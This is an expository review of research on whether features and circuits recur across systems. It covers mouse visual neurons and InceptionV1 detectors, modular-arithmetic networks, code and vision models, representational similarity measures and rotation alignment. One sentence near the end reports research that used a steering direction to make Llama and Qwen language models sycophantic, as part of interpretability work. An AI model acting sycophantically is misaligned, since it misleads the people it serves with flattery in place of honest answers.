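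For many neurons, the variations had two parts. One part kept the same pattern in every image, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images to fit it and comparing the neurons' responses with those to the original variations. In living mice, the two-part images evoked 86 percent of the response to the originals, while images in which the texture filled the whole area evoked only 31 percent.

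The two parts also tended to differ in frequency. Among 1,200 neurons chosen at random from those the model predicted well, about 77 percent had higher frequencies in the variable part of their synthesized images, and about 5 percent had higher frequencies in the fixed part. The procedure did not require a difference in frequency, which makes this result more convincing. The effect was weaker in natural photographs. When the researchers varied the content of the variable part, the median correlation between its frequency and the predicted response was only 0.09. For the fixed part, it was −0.14.

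The researchers also used pictures of birds in which they had replaced the bird and the background with stripes. In simulation, 99.1 percent of the neurons responded most strongly to an image with a boundary. Three of the four types of image contained one, so chance would give 75 percent. A better comparison is with simulated versions of the classic simple and complex cells, which respond to edges and stripes. Only 17 percent of the simple cells and 25 percent of the complex cells responded most strongly to a boundary. For about 22 percent of the mouse neurons, the two sides of the best image differed only in the orientation of their stripes, not in frequency.

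In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's authors, described differences in texture and frequency as "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". Schubert and colleagues had found a similar role for high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues themselves drew the parallel with artificial networks, but only in the discussion of their published article, where they wrote that the mouse neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors and that the two-part structure may be common to biological and artificial vision. Ding, Tran and colleagues made a stronger claim in the abstract of an April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. They wrote that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks, and took this to suggest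 that universal representations govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits this sentence. Neither version's results describe an experiment that tests the mouse images on an image classifier, and the published article does not describe any of its extended data as such a comparison.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could feed the images from the mouse experiments to InceptionV1 and check whether its fifteen detectors respond, then show mice the images optimized for those detectors. Until someone does this, the match depends on comparing a description of the detectors with a description of the mouse neurons.

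The descriptions of the mouse neurons and the InceptionV1 detectors differ in some respects. The high-frequency part of a mouse neuron's receptive field tolerates shifts in the texture, but the low-frequency part requires a particular pattern. Schubert and colleagues did not test for this asymmetry, and both of their factors respond to frequency in general. The texture in the shift-tolerant part is also fairly specific to each mouse neuron. When Ding and colleagues swapped in textures from other neurons, the response fell to 74 percent. The detectors make up only fifteen of the 256 neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, whereas the frequency bias in the mouse extends across most of the sampled neurons. The bias may therefore be a general tendency of this part of the cortex rather than the product of a dedicated family of detectors.

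The study did not compare the circuits either. Ding and colleagues analysed wiring in a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a reconstruction of the connections between its neurons, and found that neurons generally tolerated more variation than the neurons that fed them. But they didn't examine whether a two-part neuron receives high-frequency signals from one side and low-frequency signals from the other, as in InceptionV1. The analysis covered only 19 input neurons and 706 connected pairs. The researchers expect more complete reconstructions to show how several inputs together produce the two-part structure.

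There is little reason to think that the researchers found frequency differences because they were looking for them. Their method searched for images that excited the neurons, without a preset target. "Zoom In" thanked Sophia Sanborn, an author of the 2026 article, for discussing possible links between the circuits work and neuroscience, which raises a question about how independent the discovery was. But the first version of the preprint, which Ding, Tran and colleagues posted in 2023, does not list Sanborn as an author.

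The result therefore fulfils the prediction only in part. A feature like the predicted one exists in the mouse brain, and the researchers confirmed its two-part structure in living animals. Photographic blur can't fully explain why the feature forms, since mice don't learn to see from photographs. The result considerably supports the claim that features recur, but it falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" Olah and colleagues had in mind, because nobody has shown that the features in mice and models are the same. It also provides almost no evidence about circuits.

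### The Umwelt argument

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offered a different explanation for such similarities. An animal's Umwelt is the world as it can sense and act in it. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't see. On this view, how a system represents the world depends on its senses, body, goals and energy supply, as well as its surroundings. Architecture, training data and objectives constrain artificial networks in a similar way. Two systems will share features where their constraints overlap and differ elsewhere.

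They argued against the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on a single best representation of the world. If that were true, the remaining differences should be noise or signs of incomplete learning, but many are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a stellar compass. People develop specialized brain regions as they learn to read. Many image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and networks that differ only in their random starting weights can develop systematic differences.

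Bosch and colleagues also questioned the evidence for convergence, because researchers mostly compare human brains with networks trained on photographs taken by people, often with labels chosen by people. Agreement among these systems may only reflect a shared human-centred Umwelt. This objection applies to the network evidence for high-low frequency detectors, because a sharp subject against a blurred background is partly a photographer's choice, but it applies less to the mouse neurons.

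The best reply is that universality need not mean convergence on everything. A moth's stellar compass does not count against the claim that edge or boundary detectors recur in systems that have to find objects by sight. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share certain basic features, and they note that humans, mice and various models all have edge detectors. They dispute how widespread and important shared features are. Their evidence is also mainly about differences in senses, behaviour and overall patterns of activity, so it is little help in judging whether two systems with the same feature build it in the same way.

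This reply narrows the claim, though, much as the later definitions of strong universality do. The Umwelt account can also explain any similarity as overlap and any difference as a lack of it, unless researchers specify the relevant constraints beforehand. They could do so for high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert and colleagues allowed might not form on a synthetic dataset. An obvious test would be to train a network on images with everything in focus. If the detectors disappeared, their recurrence in image classifiers would be due in large part to camera blur, but if they still formed, differences in texture between objects would be enough to produce them.

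## Later tests: arithmetic networks, language models and large vision models

Arithmetic networks are easier to study than image classifiers because researchers can write the possible algorithms as formulas. Nobody knows in advance how a network should recognize a dog, so researchers comparing two image classifiers have to work out both solutions from scratch. The standard arithmetic task is modular addition, in which a network is given whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and must find the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by a fixed number $p$.

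One algorithm gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$s_k(c)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The frequency $k$ is a whole number from 1 to $p-1$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$. If $p$ is prime, $a+b-c$ must then be a multiple of $p$, which means $c$ is the right answer. So whichever frequency is used, only the right answer gets the maximum score.

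Suppose $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. Dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1, so the right answer is $c=1$.

| Candidate $c$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores highest with either frequency, but the order of the wrong answers differs. Networks often combine several frequencies, which increases the right answer's lead over the runner-up. In this example, the lead is 0.38 with either frequency alone and 1.60 with both. Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm but have different features, if one computes waves of frequency 1 and the other computes waves of frequency 2.

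Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network turns elements $a$ and $b$ into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by multiplying the result by the matrix for $c$'s inverse and adding up the diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. In other groups, the choice of frequency $k$ becomes a choice among the group's irreducible representations, its basic ways of turning elements into matrices.

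Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. However, in 50 further runs on the reorderings of five objects, which differed only in their random start, the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. They most often learned a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional representation, but some learned others, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers therefore found support for weak but not strong universality.

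The results for reorderings are stronger evidence against strong universality than a difference in frequencies in modular addition would be. If $p$ is prime, relabelling the numbers by multiplying them all by a suitable constant converts one frequency into another, so the task doesn't favour any frequency. But no relabelling can turn a one-dimensional representation of the reorderings into a four-dimensional one. The representations that networks learned weren't entirely arbitrary, though, since some were much more common than others.

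### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that the algorithm can vary too. They trained small transformers on addition modulo $p=59$. The networks they analysed most closely represented each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\omega a,\sin\omega a)$, with $\omega=2\pi k/p$.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two points. This requires multiplication, since $\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$, and attention can supply it. The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points:

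$$\cos\left(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The line from the centre of the circle through the midpoint identifies the sum. The network can read off the answer using absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that set negative totals to zero. The two algorithms give each candidate these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\omega(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

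The extra factor shrinks the pizza scores when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, it is 1 for identical inputs, 0.62 for 3 and 5, and 0.22 for 0 and 3. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. In one such network, a single circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three circles gave 91.4 percent.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention was fixed and uniform with one that had ordinary trainable attention. When they isolated single circles in the uniform network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula about 75 percent. They also measured how a small change to each input would affect the output. The effects were nearly the same for both inputs in the uniform network (a similarity of 0.99), but not in the trainable one (0.33). The clock formula generally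 predicts different effects for the two inputs. Networks with intermediate amounts of attention switched quite sharply from one pattern to the other. But these comparisons leave out many networks. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the other solutions for future work.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied that the two architectures use the same algorithm. They grouped together all the neurons with the same frequency and studied the shape that the group's activity traces out over every pair of inputs. In their model, each neuron in the first layer after attention computes the following before negative values are set to zero:

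$$N(a,b)=\cos(\omega a+\phi_L)+\cos(\omega b+\phi_R)$$

If $\phi_L=\phi_R$ in every neuron, the activity forms a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock, and found that its activity also formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99 percent of the variance.

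They also trained 703 networks for each of four architectures and recorded which inputs excited each neuron most. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two attention architectures differed by about 0.02 to 0.03. Each differed by about 0.17 to 0.21 from an architecture that has no attention, receives the two inputs side by side, and learns a torus.

This is good evidence that trainable attention rarely does the multiplication that a full clock needs. The claim of equivalence is less secure. The same study found a difference of 0.77 between the two attention architectures on Zhong and colleagues' input-sensitivity measure, a difference its appendix describes as very strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus networks as universal, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. That standard is loose, since if a network places its inputs on circles, anything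 it computes linearly from them is a projection of a torus.

Zhong and colleagues describe the networks by how the outputs depend on the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe them by the shape of the activity in groups of neurons. Networks could share that shape and still process the activity somewhat differently. Neither study matches individual features and compares the weights between them, as the 2020 standard for circuits requires.

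### Language models

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues reported "universal neurons" that recurred across separate training runs of the language model GPT-2. More recent studies compare models from different developers and examine more than single neurons.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, in two programming languages, Python and Rust. With this design, Wilam could separate differences between languages from differences between models. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept in varied settings and kept the neurons that fired in all of them. Wilam then found the neurons that fired for the keyword alone, for example in a comment. If $A$ is the set of neurons for the concept and $B$ the set for the keyword, the concept fraction is:

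$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

This is the share of the concept's neurons that don't merely respond to the word. The ranking of concepts by this fraction was similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But concept-specific activity peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. It also built up differently for six Python concepts, with many neurons responding as early as layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but almost none in DeepSeek until layers 10 to 12.

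Wilam concluded that universality holds for content but not for the organization of computation. The agreement on content is limited to a rank correlation, which shows that both models devote relatively many neurons to the same concepts, but not that those neurons do the same thing. Some of the agreement may come from the languages themselves, since Wilam found that concepts with less ambiguous keywords tend to have higher fractions. Wilam's "circuits" are sets of active neurons without the connections between them, so they aren't circuits in the sense of "Zoom In". The results also depend on the cutoff for calling a neuron active. Wilam tried three and used the strictest because the others left little to compare. A fixed cutoff could also favour different layers in two models whose activity differs in scale.

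In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) traced how six transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987. Each model was right at least 98 percent of the time. The researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a question whose answer was "no", replaced one component's activity with its activity from a "yes" question, and measured how far the output moved towards "yes".

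In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads (components that move information between words) in layer 24 had the largest effects, 0.37 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch, while the next head scored 0.07. The activity entering layer 24 did not clearly separate true comparisons from false ones, but the activity leaving it did, so these heads seem to produce the answer. Bhardia and colleagues found similar heads in three other Qwen models. In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the answer was already visible before the layer with the most influential head, and the researchers concluded that these models spread the computation over more components.

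The contrast between families is less clear in the detailed figures. Llama's top head scored 0.23 and its runner-up 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13. The Qwen models also differ from one another. When the researchers measured how much one head influenced another, the strongest connection scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. They did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma, because no small set of heads stood out in those models. Their evidence that Llama and Gemma differ from Qwen is therefore partly that they did not find a compact circuit, and they acknowledge that a more distributed one might exist.

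Two other studies suggest that circuits transfer only partly. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differ between architectures in language models with about a billion parameters. It proposes looking for regularities within a class of models, such as those that route each word through a few specialized subnetworks, instead of carrying circuits from one model to another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method for predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller model's. In tests on two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, but they did worse for harder pairs of models. Since the method is trained to find circuits that work, its success may not be due entirely to a resemblance between the models.

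### Universal Circuits in large vision models

Vision models provide more favourable evidence. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of features for several vision models and found that the models shared features ranging from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues later introduced Universal Circuits, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, to compare the computation that connects features across layers as well as the features themselves.

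Thasarathan and colleagues extended the cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates a model's computation with a small number of active features, each of which can affect several later layers. They trained a shared version on pairs of large vision models and extracted the circuit that each model used to recognize a given class, such as "rabbit". The features that appeared in both circuits, typically a few hundred, were enough to produce 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. They also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model.

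The transfer is the more convincing result, because shared features that merely correlated would be less likely to work inside another model. The unshared part of the circuits shows that two models can have the same feature and use it differently. The accuracy figures need some caution because they compare the common features with the full extracted circuits, not with the original models. A few hundred features might also be enough to recognize a rabbit even if much of the remaining computation differs. The method also gives both models a common vocabulary from the start, which could make their computations look more alike than they are.

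### Circuits that change with the input

Researchers often treat the circuit they extract as the only one for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The study varied only how common the words were in the training data. It extracted 75 circuits with a standard algorithm that removes connections one at a time if they have little effect.

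Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the circuits were not specialized by word frequency. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Repeated extractions gave different circuits even when the words were equally common. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

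Comparing connections can therefore make two models seem to differ when they don't. A 50% overlap between two models' circuits means little until researchers know how much two circuits from the same model overlap. The way researchers test circuits can also make different ones seem equivalent. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just the selected ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits might then seem to explain a task equally well only because the test restored connections that they leave out.

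### Similarity scores

Other researchers compare whole layers. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 holds that models represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

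One reason is that wider models get higher scores by chance. Under linear centered kernel alignment, two unrelated sets of random activity with $d$ dimensions, measured on $n$ inputs, have an expected score of roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.5 with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. The other reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above the chance level.

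After this correction, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Models still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local relationships converge.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that the local measure asked only which inputs were related, while the global ones also depended on numerical quantities such as distances. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into a single network, then counted the links that both models shared. This agreement also rose with model capacity. To test distances separately, they gave each shared link a weight:

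$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter, and as $\tau$ shrank, the trend towards convergence faded at both the local and the global scale. However, the strictest setting is very demanding. If the lengths differ by 1 percent, the weight is 0.99 at $\tau=1$, 0.37 at $\tau=0.01$ and practically zero at $\tau=0.0001$.

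An uncorrected score can thus make unrelated models look the same, while a strict distance test can miss that models organize their inputs in the same way.

### Features that match after a rotation

Two networks may also store the same information along different axes. If one records size on its first axis and colour on its second, and the other does the reverse, comparing them axis by axis will show no match. The main stream of activity between a transformer's layers has no naturally preferred axes, so the whole network can be rotated in this way without changing what it computes.

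McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine Pythia-70M models that differed only in their random start. McCann trained sparse autoencoders on them and compared the directions in their dictionaries. About 98 percent of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which would usually count as strong evidence of universality. But when McCann applied one model's autoencoder to another's activity, it reconstructed that activity worse than a constant average would. McCann then fitted a single rotation to align the two models:

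$$R^{*}=\arg\min_{R^{T}R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert^2$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activity on the same inputs. After the rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second model as on the first. Comparing only the dictionaries would have wrongly suggested that the autoencoder could be reused without the rotation, while the failed reconstruction would have wrongly suggested that the underlying features were different. The close match between dictionaries remains surprising, because McCann found that the rotations looked random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave most matching directions nearly perpendicular.

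A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't make two differently shaped sets of activity match. More flexible mappings can, which creates another risk of a false match. One safeguard is to test whether a mapping has predictable effects on behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a dictionary shared by Llama and Qwen language models to translate a direction that made Llama more sycophantic. The translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This supports the match for that feature, but not for the circuit behind it.
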